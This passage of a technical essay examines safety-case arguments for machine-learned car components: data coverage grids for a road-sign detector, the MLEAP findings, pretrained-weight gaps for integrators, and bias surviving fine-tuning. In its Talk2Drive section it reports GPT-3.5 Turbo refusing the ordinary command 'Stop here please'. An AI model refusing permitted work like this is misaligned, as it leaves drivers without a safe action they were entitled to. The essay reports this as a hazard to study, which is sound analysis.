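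Even 16,856 is an undercount, because each image can have only one of seven kinds of weather: clear, light or heavy rain, light or heavy fog, and light or heavy snow. Rain and fog can certainly occur together, but there is no cell for that. If rain, fog and snow were separate dimensions with three levels each, there would be 27 kinds of weather and 65,016 cells, some of which could not occur.

The BSI example does separate rain from fog. Three of its six conditions have four levels and the other three have three:

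4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations

Hawkins explains that completeness concerns whether the features are present "for all classes". The data have 43 classes of sign, which gives 43 × 1,728 = 74,304 cells. The BSI report states neither total; both come from multiplying out its table.

If each of the about 52,000 images shows one sign, they can fill at most 70% of the cells. The developers set aside a fifth of the images for internal testing, and the remaining development data could fill at most 56%. In practice the figures would be far lower, because most photographs show undamaged, unobscured signs in ordinary weather and so fall into few cells.

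DR5 requires only "viable" combinations, so coverage depends on which combinations count as viable. If half of them could not occur, 37,152 cells would remain, and the images could in principle fill them all. But neither worked example lists the combinations that are not viable, and it is easy to mistake an unlikely combination for an impossible one. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car using its high beam in fog, on a rainy day with ice on the road, as another vehicle approaches on the wrong side. They note that this is within the ODD even though nobody would expect to find it in the development data. A developer who ruled it out as not viable would raise the coverage figure without reducing the danger.

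### Asking for less than every combination

The number of cells multiplies with each added condition, so developers usually aim to cover less than the full grid. One option is to cover every pair of levels from different conditions. The BSI example has 183 such pairs of levels: 48 from the three pairs of four-level conditions (16 each), 108 from the nine pairs of a four-level and a three-level condition (12 each), and 27 from the three pairs of three-level conditions (9 each). The same method works for triples, and for a grid that includes the class of sign as a seventh dimension.

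| What the data must include | Six conditions | Six conditions and 43 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Every single level | 21 | 64 |
| Every pair of levels | 183 | 1,086 |
| Every triple of levels | 847 | 8,716 |
| Every full combination | 1,728 | 74,304 |

Each image counts towards many pairs. An image of a damaged sign in heavy rain at dusk counts towards rain with damage, rain with darkness, and damage with darkness, so a couple of dozen well-chosen images would cover all 183 pairs. The 52,000 images could plausibly cover even the 8,716 triples, if the developers looked for the rare combinations.

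The idea of covering every pair of conditions comes from software testing, where experience suggests that most bugs need only one or two particular settings to appear. It is less clear that this holds for a learned detector. Fog, a branch and poor light each remove some of the information in an image, and a detector may cope with any two of them but not with all three. A data set could cover every pair and still contain no image with all three, which is the combination that the BSI example's verification team added by hand.

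Another option is situation coverage, which counts the external situations a system has faced, whereas older software measures count the lines of code a test has run. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) apply it to faults in a car's camera. They list 22 factors, such as a misaligned sensor, a scratched lens, distortion by the windscreen and an unstable power supply, and give each two or three states. They sort the factors into five groups and combine states only within a group, after removing combinations they consider infeasible. This leaves grids of 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 cells, or 252 in all.

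Almost all of the reduction in cells comes from keeping the groups separate. Multiplying the five grids together would give about 81 million cells, while removing infeasible combinations eliminated only 36, all in one group. But with separate groups, some ordinary combinations have no cell. Lens scratches are in the usage group and low light is in the environment group, so no cell represents a scratched lens at night. Shahbeigi and colleagues present the method as a proposal, without experiments, and use the grids to write robustness requirements rather than to check training data. They leave choosing the most critical cells to future work.

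Developers can also fill cells with synthetic samples, as the BSI example does for heavy rain. This raises the count quickly but may add little information. Hawkins and colleagues describe a cancer classifier that must tolerate chest X-rays rotated by up to 15 degrees, so its developers rotate each image in one-degree steps. Fifteen rotated copies of one X-ray fill fifteen cells, but they all show the same patient. For simulated data, Hawkins and colleagues require developers to identify how the simulation differs from the real world and show that the differences do not matter for safety.

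Finally, developers can leave a cell empty and justify the gap. For the half-hidden 40 mph sign in early-morning rain, they might argue that the detector should cope because they have pictures of the sign 40% and 60% hidden in the same conditions. That is reasonable for one cell, but nobody can write a separate justification for each of more than 22,000 empty cells, so the developers need general rules about which gaps are harmless. Such rules are claims about how the detector generalises, and someone has to test them.

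### What the MLEAP project found

The most thorough attempt to measure coverage in practice is an aviation project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). EASA initiated it, and the EU's Horizon Europe programme funded it. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out between 2022 and 2024. Their conclusions are not EASA's official position. They tried methods on three applications: transcribing air-traffic control radio, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

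The slides in EASA's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day Conference* (2024) report that the team found more than 80 methods for assessing completeness and representativeness and selected about 20 for testing. Most were not ready to use. The final report adds that almost no tools exist specifically for these two properties, so the team used more general measures, and the results always needed expert analysis. It advises developers never to rely on a single method and to combine checks on the data before training with checks on the trained model. It also says the problem is hard in principle, because an objective estimate of either property "requires knowing the exact extent and distributions of the phenomena". For a car, that would mean knowing everything that can happen on its roads and how often.

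One of the methods is similar to counting cells. It searches the data for maximum uncovered patterns, the most general combinations of conditions that have too few samples. If the road-sign data had no images of heavy rain in the dark, the method would report that one pair of conditions instead of listing the 6,192 cells that contain it. The team considered the method useful for assessing completeness, but best suited to data with a few categories. Its results depended on the threshold set for having enough samples.

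The data for the collision-avoidance system were clearly complete, because they came from tables covering a known set of inputs. But they were very unbalanced, and the team questioned whether they were representative or even learnable. Coverage was much harder to judge for radio speech. The team hoped to assess it by turning recordings into embeddings, lists of numbers that would be close together for utterances with similar meanings, but none of the four kinds they tried captured meaning.

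The most revealing result came from the aircraft photographs, a data set that the developers had enlarged by augmentation (adding altered copies of existing images). On a simplified map of the images' features, the enlarged set was denser but covered a smaller area, which the team interpreted as higher completeness and lower representativeness. One could also call the smaller area a loss of coverage, which shows how loosely such indicators fit the definitions. The team then examined which of the network's internal units responded to the images. They saw no difference in trend between the original and the augmented data, and concluded that "the model does not learn from it". Unit activity is only an indirect sign of learning, and this is one data set, but the finding is directly relevant to whether filling cells makes a model safer.

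### From coverage to safety

Suppose that a developer fills every cell in the grid. To conclude from this that the detector is safe on the car's roads, one would have to accept three premises:

- The dimensions and levels include everything that affects the detector on those roads.
- If a cell contains enough images, the detector has learned to find signs in that cell.
- If the detector finds the signs in some images from a cell, it will find them in the others.

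AMLAS does not make this inference, since its data argument is only that the data make a safe model possible. But a reader who sees a full grid in a safety case may well make the inference.

The lists from York differ in the dimensions they include. The AMLAS count includes snow and time of day but not glare or damage to the sign, while the BSI table includes glare and damage but not snow. Neither includes a scratched lens or a misaligned camera, both of which Shahbeigi and colleagues consider. These lists are illustrations and were not meant to be complete, but they show that a data set could score 100% on one list and have large gaps on another.

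Experts can draw up a better list of dimensions, and for images there is little else to rely on. The MLEAP team notes that for data with very many features, such as images, developers often cannot know all the relevant ones in advance, or even afterwards. A model can also rely on features no expert would think to list. If all the foggy photographs came from one road lined with conifers, the detector might learn to find signs in fog only when there are conifers behind them. A coverage check would not reveal this, because the fog cells would be full and background vegetation would not be a dimension. Adding dimensions helps, but it multiplies the number of cells. Adding snow with three levels would turn the 74,304 cells into 222,912.

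**The detector may not have learned to handle the images in a full cell.** Training usually minimises the average error over all the development data. If a cell has 5 of the 41,600 development images, it accounts for about 0.01% of that average, so the detector could fail on all five with almost no effect on its training score. Developers can give rare images more weight, but the coverage figure is the same whether they do or not.

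The opposite problem is memorisation. In an experiment that the MLEAP report cites, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image networks on data with randomly assigned labels and found that the networks could fit the entire set. There was no rule to learn, so the networks had memorised which label belonged to which image. A detector can likewise get every training image in a cell right without having learned anything that would help with a new one. Hawkins and colleagues insist on hiding the verification data from developers for this reason. They point out that, given any single difficult sample, developers can find a model that avoids that failure but is no more robust to the wider class of failures it belongs to.

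A model can also perform well in a cell that has no training data. A detector trained on 30 mph and 50 mph signs in heavy rain will probably recognise a 40 mph sign in heavy rain, because it has learned how rain changes an image and what a 40 looks like. Everyone who uses a neural network depends on this kind of generalisation. So whether a cell contains data does not show whether the detector will work there.

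**Differences within a cell.** Two images of a 40 mph sign that is 50% hidden belong to the same cell, even if different halves are covered. If a branch covers the right half, the 4 is visible and the limit is almost certainly 40. If it covers the left half, only the 0 is visible, so the limit could be 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70. No detector could read the limit from that frame alone, however many images it had trained on in which the 4 was visible.

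Levels that stand for a range of values have the same weakness. The BSI detector kept its required score only up to a haze level of 0.5. If "high" fog ran from 0.4 to 0.7, the detector would pass in one part of the cell and fail in another, and training or testing only on the thinner fog would hide this. Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask developers to justify how they divide a continuous quantity into levels. Finer levels make each cell more uniform, but replacing the three levels of obscuration in the BSI table with the eight in the AMLAS example would raise the number of cells from 74,304 to 198,144. The number of tests would be higher still, because each cell would need enough of them to support a statistical conclusion.

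### What full access to the data is worth

Coverage is much better at revealing problems than at ruling them out. The BSI developers found that they had too few images with heavy rain, and could add more before anyone drove the car. A count of images at each level of rain would have been enough to find this shortage, without the 74,304 cells.

An integrator without access to the pretraining data loses this early warning and the chance to correct the data. It can still use the grid to plan its tests, because the dimensions and levels come from its own ODD. The integrator will find out from these tests if the detector does badly in heavy rain, but it will find out later and won't know whether missing data are to blame. Even if the detector does well, the integrator has less reason than the BSI developers to expect good performance in rain that nobody tested, because the developers know that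 the detector trained on images of heavy rain.

That reason is valid but modest, particularly as some of those images were synthetic. An assessor should therefore compare the integrator's position with what the developers of the road-sign detector could show: a list of conditions chosen by experts, at least 30% of the combinations empty unless many of them turn out to be impossible, and no direct evidence from the data that the detector had learned the rest. The developers could not have produced a full grid either.

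## Which parts of the argument an integrator cannot supply

The developers of the road-sign detector could open any image they had trained on. An integrator that starts from someone else's model usually can't, and it is tempting to conclude that it cannot make the data argument at all. The reasoning would be:

1. The method requires all the data used in the lifecycle to satisfy the data requirements.
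2. Pretraining data are data used in the lifecycle.
3. The integrator can neither specify nor inspect the pretraining data.
4. Therefore, the integrator cannot support the claim that the data are sufficient.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is too strong as it stands.

### Must all the data satisfy the requirements?

In the AMLAS guidance, Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to support claim G3.3, that the data satisfy the data requirements, with a demonstration that covers "all of the data used throughout the lifecycle (development, test and verification)". But they let developers keep data that fall short if the developers justify each discrepancy.

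This is of limited use to an integrator, because developers have to find a discrepancy before they can justify it. The developers in the road-sign example knew that a different camera had taken their images, so they could compare the two cameras and argue that the difference was harmless. An integrator that has never seen the pretraining images doesn't know whether they include enough foggy roads, so it has no specific discrepancy to justify.

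ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the form of the argument to each project, but it still calls for the two-way link between safety requirements and dataset requirements that Abbaspour and colleagues emphasise. An integrator can make this link for images it collects itself. For the pretraining data, there is usually no dataset requirement to link to, because the provider did not choose the data with road hazards, such as a missed stop sign, in mind.

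### Do pretraining data count?

This is the most debatable premise. Hawkins and colleagues define development data as the data used to create a model. On a broad reading, this includes pretraining data, which helped to create the model. Paterson and colleagues define development data slightly differently, as what the development team uses to create the model. On a narrow reading, this includes only the integrator's own data, because its team used the provider's weights but not the provider's data.

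The worked example favours the narrow reading. In it, the developers reuse the network from an autonomous truck. Paterson and colleagues treat this as a decision in the model-learning stage, which developers record in the model development log, and do not apply any of the five data requirements to the images that trained the truck's network.

However, the narrow reading has the odd consequence that this part of the data argument becomes easier the less work an integrator does on the model. For example, an integrator that only writes prompts for a language model has no development data, so it is trivially true that all its development data satisfy the requirements.

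Under the narrow reading, the integrator must still support G3.2, the claim that data meeting the data requirements make a safe model possible. Suppose it fine-tunes an image model on 2,000 pictures of road signs, all of which meet the requirements. If training started from random weights, 2,000 pictures would almost certainly be too few. They may be enough here because the pretrained weights already respond to edges, shapes and lettering. The integrator's justification therefore depends on those weights, which depend on the pretraining data. The AMLAS argument about model learning has the same problem. It includes claims that the model's parameters and development process are appropriate, with the development log as evidence, but the integrator's log begins only after the provider's work has ended.

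The wide reading fits the purpose of the data argument better, even if the narrow one fits the worked example. Assessors want the data argument because it gives them a reason to trust the detector in situations that nobody tested, so any data that shaped how the detector generalises are relevant, whoever used them. An integrator that adopts the narrow reading should at least show it as an assumption in its GSN diagram, so that an assessor can challenge it.

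Developers who reuse existing data under AMLAS have to explain why the data suit the new purpose, and an integrator could write a similar explanation for pretrained weights. That explanation would rest on how similar the original and new tasks are, like the argument about trucks and cars, and its strength would depend on how much the integrator knows about the original task.

### Can the integrator specify or inspect the data?

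The premise that an integrator can neither specify nor see the training data combines two separate limitations. No one who receives a finished model can specify its pretraining data, because the training is over. A very large customer might pay a provider to train a new model to its requirements, but a customer that commissions a model could use AMLAS more or less as written.

Integrators cannot inspect the training data of many pretrained models, but there are exceptions. Some providers publish their data, and a company that reuses its own network may still have the original images on its servers.

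### Four separate gaps

Discussions of pretrained models often run together four problems that have different remedies:

- **Access:** the integrator cannot see the data.
- **Derivation:** nobody collected the data to meet this product's requirements.
- **Independence:** the integrator cannot show that its verification data were absent from pretraining.
- **Traceability:** the provider may change the model, so the integrator's evidence may be about a version that is no longer in use.

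Without access to the pretraining data, the integrator cannot check it for relevance, completeness, accuracy or balance. The lack of access also makes it harder to rely on a second model as a backup. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) identifies shared training data as a source of common-cause failure. If two providers trained on the same mislabelled images, their models may both misread the same sign. An integrator that cannot see either data set cannot rule this out.

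Access to the training data would not close the derivation gap. Suppose an integrator could search a provider's entire collection of web photographs and check it against DR1 to DR5. Hardly any of the images resemble those from the car's camera, so the collection fails DR1. It includes signs from all over the world, so it fails DR2. If the images have captions instead of bounding boxes, DR3 cannot be applied, and nobody will have equalised the number of each sign for DR4. The collection might come closest to meeting DR5, because a large enough one probably shows signs in most combinations of weather and light, but someone would have to label those conditions to find out.

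The integrator learned from the search that most of the data do not meet its requirements. This hardly shows that the detector is unsafe, since a model may learn useful things about lettering from photographs of shop fronts. DR1 to DR5 describe data for training a detector on its particular task, and neither worked example derives requirements for data that teach a model general visual skills.

The derivation gap does not necessarily defeat the argument, because AMLAS requires the data to meet the requirements regardless of why they were collected. But developers who control the collection can add missing data before training, as the road-sign developers did with heavy rain. An integrator that finds the same shortage in pretraining data can add heavy-rain data only when it fine-tunes the model.

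To show that the tests are independent, AMLAS requires a verification log of the measures that kept the verification data from the development team. Those measures keep the data from the integrator's own developers, but a provider may have trained on the same images years before the project began. If the German road images in the worked example are on the public web, a model trained on web images may already have learned from the ones the integrator sets aside for verification. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) raises a related concern that foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data, may have been trained on inputs that a tester regards as unlike the training data. An integrator can avoid much of this problem by photographing new signs after the provider has finished training, even if it never sees the pretraining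 data.

"Traceability" here means the link between a piece of evidence and the version of the model it describes, though engineers also use the word for other links, such as the one between safety requirements and data requirements. In AMLAS, the claim that the model satisfies its safety requirements refers to one specific model. If the provider replaces that model, the old test results do not show that the new one is safe. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* calls for frameworks that re-certify models as they change. An integrator can avoid this problem by keeping a fixed copy of the weights, which does not require access to the training data.

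### The data artefacts, one by one

The table covers the artefacts of the AMLAS data stage for an integrator that fine-tunes a model on its own images but cannot see the pretraining data.

| Artefact | Can the integrator produce it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| L: data requirements | Yes | Any influence on what the provider collected |
| M: justification report | In part | A reason to think that the unseen data and its own data are sufficient together |
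| N: development data | In part | The pretraining data |
| O: internal test data | Yes | Proof that the provider did not train on them |
| P: verification data | Yes | The same proof |
| Q: data generation log | In part | The provider's decisions about collecting, filtering and labelling |
| R: data argument pattern | Yes | Nothing |
| S: data validation results | In part | Any check of the pretraining data |
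| T: data argument | In part | Support for every claim about the pretraining data |

The integrator can supply only the blank template (R) without reservation. New, unpublished images would remove the reservation about O and P. The justification report (M) is the hardest to fix, because its expert reviewers have to judge whether the integrator's images are enough without knowing what the model had already learned.

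GSN lets the integrator present this honestly in the data argument (T). The integrator can split G3.3 into one claim about its own data and another about the pretraining data, support the first with validation results, and put a hollow diamond under the second to mark it as undeveloped. An assessor can then see where the support ends. If the integrator instead wrote "the data" throughout and attached validation results for 2,000 images, the diagram would look complete, even though those results would cover only a very small part of the data behind the model.

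### Four cases

The size of each gap depends on the model and on how the integrator received it. Consider four possibilities:

- A car maker sends drivers' spoken requests to a closed language model through the provider's interface.
- It downloads the weights of a general image model whose provider does not disclose the data, and fine-tunes the model to find road signs.
- It does the same with an image model whose provider has published the training data.
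- It reuses a vision network that its own engineers trained for a truck.

| Case | Access | Derivation | Independence | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed language model behind an interface | None | None | Only with new tests, and perhaps only once | None, unless the contract fixes the version |
| Open weights, undisclosed data | None | None | Only with images that are new or were never public | Yes, with a fixed copy |
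| Open weights, published data | Yes, by searching and sampling | None | Largely, though a search can miss altered copies | Yes, with a fixed copy |
| In-house network from another product | Yes, if the company kept the data | In part | Yes, if the records are good | Yes |

The closed language model has all four gaps. Its independence gap can widen during the project, because the integrator has to send each test input to the provider. If the provider trains a later version on those inputs, they are no longer new to the model, so the integrator needs a contract that forbids such training.

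Published data close the access gap and most of the independence gap, but they don't help with derivation. Only the in-house network comes close to closing the derivation gap. The truck's engineers presumably derived their data requirements from the truck's hazards, and missing a stop sign is dangerous in a truck too. The company can compare the two sets of requirements for differences that matter, such as a higher camera or different roads. But if the truck's engineers started from weights trained on web photographs, as is common for image networks, the company has the same gaps for those weights. It may not realise this if the engineers who chose them have left.

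So the premise that an integrator can neither specify nor inspect the data is true of two of these cases. The original conclusion would be more accurate if it said that an integrator normally cannot show that the pretraining data meet requirements derived from its own product. The integrator can still make the data argument for its own images, and in some cases can close the gaps in independence and traceability.

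### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues use two kinds of safety work to describe the division between provider and integrator. Downstream safety is the traditional kind, in which engineers assess a system in the setting where people will use it, considering factors such as road layout, speed limits and weather. Upstream safety covers model properties that matter in any application, such as whether the model can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb.

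They argue that downstream safety requires seeing the design, which the provider of a closed model does not disclose. They also argue that components are hard to assure when they were developed out of context, before anyone knew which product would contain them. A general image model is an extreme example. The supplier of a brake controller can state what it assumed about the vehicle, but the image model's provider may not have considered vehicles at all.

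In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at York (2025) propose a structure that brings the two kinds of work together. They put AMLAS in a module for models with a specific purpose and give general-purpose models a separate module. They define a general-purpose model as one created without explicit consideration of the final system, which also fits a general image model. Because purpose-specific models often build on general ones, they add an optional link between the two modules.

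The link shows where the missing support could go, but the general-purpose module does not contain it. The module's main claim is that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes, and its evidence comes from evaluations, audits and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour). Habli and colleagues illustrate it with a joint British and American evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which covered biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and safeguards against misuse. An integrator that needed to know whether its model had learned to recognise signs in fog would not find that evidence in the module. Habli and colleagues add that safety arguments for general-purpose models are at an early stage and have not yet had independent scrutiny.

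### The Talk2Drive trial

Feakins and colleagues, three researchers at York and one at Jaguar Land Rover, examined the closed language model in more detail. They wrote a safety argument for a car that takes spoken commands, then ran an experiment to test whether the evidence would support it.

The argument starts from a claim about a language-model feature in a particular vehicle architecture and application. It then narrows to one hazard, delayed steering, with two possible causes:

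- **Value misalignment.** ISO/PAS 8800 defines value alignment as agreement between the system's behaviour and both human values and the intent that people expect of the system. To control misalignment, the integrator selects a suitable model, evaluates it and adds guardrails.
- **Latency,** the delay before the system responds. The controls are the computing hardware, the choice of model, and continuous testing and monitoring.

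None of the claims Feakins and colleagues describe is about the training data. The integrator can choose the model, test it and put safeguards around it, and these steps replace the argument about the data. They mark several parts of their argument as incomplete, including the safety monitor, because it is unclear how such a monitor would work.

The researchers used Talk2Drive for the experiment. The speech recogniser Whisper transcribes what the driver says, and a language model receives the transcript with a prompt for the driving situation. The model then selects a script that operates the vehicle. For each of the four models, the researchers spoke the same 30 commands into a laptop microphone, ten for each driving situation. They switched off the system's memory so that earlier runs could not affect later ones.

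| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Agreement with keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (language model only) | 105.1 s | 19 of 30 |

At 30 mph, a car travels about 25 metres during the shortest of these average delays and 1.4 kilometres during the longest single delay. The researchers abandoned a fifth model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, because it was too slow. They conclude that models that reason step by step before answering are unsuitable for cars. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one completed run and one abandoned run, though they accept that smaller or more efficient models might do better.

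The agreement figures measure how well each model's choices match simple keyword rules in Talk2Drive. These rules can be wrong, so the figures are not accuracy scores. For "Please speed up", the rules select a change to the left lane. All four models did the same, so they agreed with the rules without doing what the driver asked.

Some errors also came from the speech recogniser. The models received transcripts with average word error rates between about 9% and 17%. When the driver said "Slow down and move to the right lane", the run with Claude Opus 4.5 chose the left lane, but Whisper had returned an empty transcript, so the language model can hardly have misunderstood the instruction. Choosing the left lane would still have been dangerous on a real road, and Feakins and colleagues count acting on badly garbled speech as a hazard.

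At a junction, the driver said "Stop here please", and GPT-3.5 Turbo refused, replying, "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." The other three models chose to stop. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the oldest of the four, so its refusal is weak evidence of how often newer models refuse. But it is also Talk2Drive's default model, so anyone who ran the system as supplied would have been using it.

The integrator did not need the pretraining data to discover this failure, but it lacks an explanation that would help it predict which other commands the model might refuse. Testing thirty commands is not enough to settle that, because a model that obeyed 30 randomly chosen commands could still have a true refusal rate of almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. Developers who had trained the model could look for the examples that taught it to refuse, correct them and retrain it. The integrator of a closed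 model can change the prompt, choose another model or add a safeguard, and then has to test the result.

Rob Alexander, another York researcher, similarly warns in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (2026) that using generative AI to turn spoken instructions into a car's movements "could be extremely dangerous", because almost none of the usual guarantees for safety-critical software exist for it. He calls for laboratory research, common standards and specialised safety analyses before anyone uses it this way.

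### Has AMLAS failed?

A defender of AMLAS can reply that the method is meant for purpose-built models, so not fitting other kinds of model does not make it a failure. Paterson and colleagues openly place large language models outside its main scope. They would like to extend it to reinforcement learning, unsupervised tasks, graph neural networks and neurosymbolic reasoning, but they do not mention language models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, likewise observe that general-purpose AI can be developed in ways that exceed the context-specific limits of established methods.

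The reply is convincing for the closed language model. An integrator that cannot complete the AMLAS template for such a model has chosen the wrong template. Its failure to complete the template does not show that AMLAS is unsound or that the model is unsafe.

The reply is less convincing for a road-sign detector with pretrained weights. The 2025 paper limits AMLAS by type of model, not by where the weights came from, and its example of a model that AMLAS covers is a convolutional neural network, a standard type of image network. Habli and colleagues reserve the AMLAS module for models "trained and tested for a specific purpose". The integrator has tested the detector for its purpose, but only the last part of the training served that purpose. AMLAS therefore appears to apply to the detector, and the worked example includes the reuse of weights. But neither the guidance nor the 2025 paper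 explains what to do about the data behind those weights, beyond a judgement that the old and new tasks are similar.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to a detector that runs in the car, whoever trained the model. A car maker that installs a detector trained by someone else still has to give an assessor an account of the training data, even though it has never seen most of that data.

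## Arguing from the fine-tuning data

A car maker that downloads an image model controls only the data it fine-tunes the model on. It can write data requirements for its road-sign detector, collect images that meet them, fine-tune the model on those images and limit the data argument to them. This relies on the narrow reading of "development data", which covers only the data that the integrator's own team used.

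This workaround needs nothing from the provider except the weights, and the road-sign example sets a precedent for it by reusing the truck's network.

### The truck's weights

The developers in that example reasoned that similar driving scenes would lead to similar weights, so starting from the truck's weights would speed up training without compromising the safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues present the similarity as a belief, while Hawkins states it as a fact in the BSI report. Neither gives a measurement or describes the truck's images.

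Even if the weights are close, that mostly explains why training is faster and is weak evidence of how the detector will behave. Two networks with very different weights can give identical outputs, and a small change in weights can alter some outputs a great deal. The safety conclusion therefore depends on how similar the driving scenes are and on tests of the finished detector. The similarity is easy to overestimate. For example, if the truck drove only on motorways, its network's training data would contain hardly any stop signs.

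The rest of the AMLAS process might not reveal a fault inherited from the truck's weights. The developers train many candidate models and choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. If every candidate started from those weights, they may all have the same fault, and comparing them would not reveal it.

### Two safety cases without pretrained weights

Two of the fullest published AMLAS safety cases don't need to justify inherited weights. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the complete safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. Its detector has about 7.5 million weights, and the development log records that the team trained it without any pretrained ones.

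They could do this because the simulator labelled every image automatically. They set aside about a fifth of the development data, 27,843 images, to tune the detector, so they must have had roughly 139,000 in all. The ODD was also very simple, with one pedestrian or object in each scenario. An integrator that has to photograph real roads and pay people to draw boxes will rarely have so many images for such an easy task.

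The other safety case, in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023), is for a satellite component that finds wildfires. The component uses a U-Net, a network that labels each pixel of an image as fire or not fire. Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues shrank the network to suit small image tiles and trained it on Landsat-8 satellite images. They explain their choice of network, loss function and learning rate, but do not mention pretrained weights.

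Their results show how a developer benefits from knowing its training data. The component missed only 8 fires in 1,000 internal test tiles and raised no false alarms. But when a separate organisation tested it on images from around the world, it failed on every urban one, with many false detections. Hawkins and colleagues already knew that the automatic labelling of their training data could mark intense heat in cities as fire. This is an obvious possible cause of the failures, though they do not prove it. They recorded that the component is unsuitable for urban areas. A developer that started from someone else's weights could have found the same failures and imposed the same limit, but it would also have had to consider the provider's data as a possible cause.

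### What the argument assumes

Suppose an integrator shows that its fine-tuning images meet DR1 to DR5. To get from there to confidence in the detector, it needs three more premises:

- Fine-tuning determines how the detector behaves throughout the ODD.
- Anything that remains from pretraining is harmless there.
- Fine-tuning does not introduce a new hazard.

The integrator does not always need both of the first two. If the detector has learned to handle fog from the fine-tuning images, what it learned about fog from the provider's images hardly matters. If it has not, it relies on what it learned in pretraining, and the integrator has to argue that this is good enough. The data argument covers neither point, because it describes the fine-tuning images but not how much of the old model they replaced.

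### Why pretraining can survive fine-tuning

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a simple linear model to explain why old behaviour can survive. The model multiplies each feature of the input x by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the score w·x. Let y be 1 if the image shows a stop sign and 0 if it doesn't. For each fine-tuning example (xᵢ, yᵢ), training changes the weights as follows:

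w ← w − η(σ(w·xᵢ) − yᵢ)xᵢ

Here η is the learning rate, which controls the size of the step, and σ converts the score into a probability. The part in brackets is a single number, the model's error on that example. Each step therefore adds a multiple of xᵢ to the weights, and after any number of steps on n examples:

w = w₀ + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ

where w₀ stands for the pretrained weights and each c is a number. Now take a pattern of features v that is orthogonal to every fine-tuning example, so that xᵢ·v = 0 for all of them. It follows that w·v = w₀·v. The model responds to that pattern exactly as it did before fine-tuning.

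A made-up detector with three features shows how this could matter. A positive score means that the detector reports a stop sign.

| Feature | Pretrained weight | Weight after fine-tuning on images without snow |
|---|---|---|
| Octagonal outline | 1 | 2 |
| Red surface | 1 | 1.5 |
| Snow | −4 | −4 |

Perhaps the provider's snowy photographs were mostly of ski slopes, so the model learned that snow and stop signs don't appear together. Fine-tuning raises the score of a stop sign in clear weather from 2 to 3.5. In snow, the sign scores −0.5 and the detector misses it. The fine-tuning images could still meet DR5, because DR5 is derived from a list of conditions that doesn't include snow.

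With few images and many features, a linear model can retain many such leftovers. A set of 2,000 images can cover at most 2,000 independent directions, but a high-definition frame contains over six million numbers.

Real detectors are not linear. Each weight affects the response to many patterns, so fine-tuning on clear days will also change how the detector responds to snow. But nothing in the fine-tuning data pushes that change in the right direction, so the detector could get better or worse in snow.

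Three common characteristics of fine-tuning make it easier for old behaviour to survive. Engineers usually choose a low learning rate so that training doesn't destroy the features that made the pretrained model useful. The updates also shrink as the error shrinks, so training does little to remove unwanted behaviour that gives the right answer on the fine-tuning images. And engineers often freeze some layers (keep their weights fixed) to save computing time or because they have few images. If they freeze everything except the last layer, the detector can only combine the provider's features in new ways. If those features are the same for a distant stop sign and a red tail light, training the last layer cannot separate them.

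### Evidence that models inherit unwanted cues

A spurious cue is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data without being a reliable sign of it. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), Muhumuza and Kalenzi tracked one such cue through the fine-tuning of an image network that Google had pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of general photographs. The network divides each image into 196 patches and has 144 attention heads, components that determine how much weight each patch receives.

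When they gave it chest X-rays, one head concentrated on the text that hospital equipment stamps in the corner. In 123 of 200 X-rays, it gave the corner more than twice as much attention on average as the middle of the image, where the lungs are. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on X-rays in two ways:

- They trained only the last two of its twelve layers, and 122 of the 123 images remained affected.
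- They trained all twelve layers, and 121 of the 123 remained affected.

The result for two layers is unsurprising, because the head is in the eighth layer and training later layers can't change what an earlier one does. The result for all twelve is more informative, although the learning rate fell by 15% with each layer towards the input, so the first layer trained at about a sixth of the rate of the last.

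This is good evidence that an inherited feature can persist, but weak evidence that it does harm. The fine-tuning X-rays had the same kind of text in the corner, which the researchers explain is correlated with how common a disease is at each hospital. Fine-tuning therefore created no pressure to remove the feature. The feature also had no clear effect on diagnoses. When the researchers switched off the head in a similar network that someone else had trained to read X-rays, 10 of 200 predictions changed, and predictions for the affected images were no more likely to change than the others. Switching off three heads changed 20 predictions, again with no greater effect on the affected images. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the information in several places. Alternatively, the corner text may have little influence on the diagnosis.

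The older experiments by Salman and colleagues test the integrator's problem better, because they removed the cue from the fine-tuning data. In one, the researchers pretrained a network to tell dogs from cats using photographs in which people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats, then fine-tuned it on photographs without people. The network was still highly sensitive to people in the picture, whether fine-tuning had retrained only the last layer or every layer.

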